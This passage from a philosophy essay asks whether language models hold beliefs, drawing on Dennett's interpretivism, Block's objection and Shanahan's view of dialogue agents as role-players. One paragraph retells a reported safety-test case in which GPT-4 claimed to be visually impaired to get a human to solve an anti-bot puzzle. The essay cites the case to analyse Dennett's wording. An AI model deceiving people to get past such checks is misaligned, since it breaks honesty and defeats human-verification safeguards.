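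Interpretivists can point to Smolin and Wilder's results, which show that attributing beliefs to capable models is useful. The argument from embodiment is also weaker for false-belief stories than for beliefs about the world. Sam's bag exists only in the text, and a model has the same access to it as a human reader does. If a person can believe that there is popcorn in a fictional bag after reading two sentences, a lack of hands or eyes would not by itself stop a model from believing it too. Models that run as agents can also check at least some of their beliefs by opening files or searching the web, and can discover that they were wrong.

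Someone may object that a model's states have meaning only because people interpret them, while ours have meaning in their own right. Dennett met this objection in the 1990s while working on Cog, a humanoid robot, with engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) writes that the team would not be impressed to hear that Cog lacked "intrinsic intentionality" unless someone could show that Cog would then blunder about or fail to learn something. Likewise, anyone who says that a model's beliefs about Sam are not genuine should be able to say which mistakes about Sam it will make. This is a fair demand for systems that people can actually build, although a follower of Block can refuse it, since Block's machine makes no mistakes and still has no beliefs.

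### The model or the character it plays

Shanahan and colleagues also object that the attribution may belong to a character and not to the model. They compare a dialogue agent to an improvising actor. The text at the start of a conversation describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as such an assistant would. The model keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than settling on one.

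Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the agent to think of an object and tries to guess it. When the user gives up, the agent names an object that fits all of its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the agent may name a different object that also fits. A person who had thought of an object at the start would name the same object each time. In their view, the characters can appear to have beliefs, but the system that produces them has none, "not even simulated versions".

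In Sally's case, the objection is that the model is playing a competent adult, who would answer "basket". The same model might answer "box" if asked to play a three-year-old. It would then be odd to say that the model itself had changed its mind about what Sally believes.

But some roles require a real ability. An actor can play someone in love without loving anyone, whereas an actor who plays a chess master in a real game has to find good moves if nobody supplies them. Likewise, a model that plays someone who is good at working out what Sally believes has to work it out itself in stories it has never seen. Even to play the three-year-old well, it has to distinguish the wrong answer from the right one. The ability therefore belongs to the model, whether we attribute the belief to the model or to the character it plays.

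The twenty-questions argument is also weaker here. The agent's object could change because nothing in the conversation had fixed it, but the story fixes what Sally believes. If a model gives the same answer every time we rerun it, we have no sign that the answer was undecided. As Shanahan and colleagues note, an agent could also write down its object in a hidden monologue and keep to it, and reasoning models now routinely write such intermediate steps. Their paper is about base models, which developers have not yet trained to behave as one consistent character.

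They concede that the distinction starts to look "a little moot" once role play has real effects, for instance through email. In a later paper, *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan goes further. He expects talk of an agent's "beliefs" to become increasingly apt, and suggests that features such as persistent memory could narrow the gap between playing a role and really having needs, desires and a self.

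The objection still matters for personhood because the candidate could be the trained network, one running conversation, or a character that appears in many conversations. Smolin and Wilder show one way to study this. They let a model reason about a case for a while, then made several copies of it and questioned each separately. The beliefs they inferred changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on, so they think it is sometimes useful to ascribe beliefs to one conversation rather than to the network behind it. Reciprocity would then also belong to the conversation and might end with it. That fits badly with Dennett's other conditions, since people hold each other responsible for past actions.

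### Dennett on language models

Dennett discussed language models in Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), an interview from about six months before he died in April 2024. He called them "largely unanticipated, certainly by me". He had spent most of the previous few months warning about "counterfeit people", programs that pass for human beings, because he feared they would destroy the trust on which civilisation depends. He did not say whether language models have beliefs, or beliefs about beliefs.

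Dennett retold a magazine story in which GPT-4, during safety testing, claimed to be visually impaired to get a person to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. In his words, it "tricked a human being". Taken literally, that describes a second-order system, one that wants someone to believe something false, but Dennett used such language freely. In *Conditions of Personhood*, he defended loggers who say that a young spruce wants to spread its limbs, and wrote that a small fire under an apple tree in late autumn can "trick" it into "thinking it's spring". His phrase "counterfeit people" suggests that he did not regard the programs as persons, but failing any one of his six conditions would be enough to rule them out.

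He may also have become less of an interpretivist. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, reports that by 2017 he thought genuine minds need a different architecture from the one he had once assumed, with parts that have simpler forms of caring and agency. Nothing in the design of a language model suggests that its attention heads care about anything. If this architecture is necessary for having beliefs, predicting a system well is not enough to establish that it has them, and premise 3 is false on Dennett's own later view. In 1976 he had rejected such requirements because he thought every attempt to define really having a belief set conditions that were too strong.
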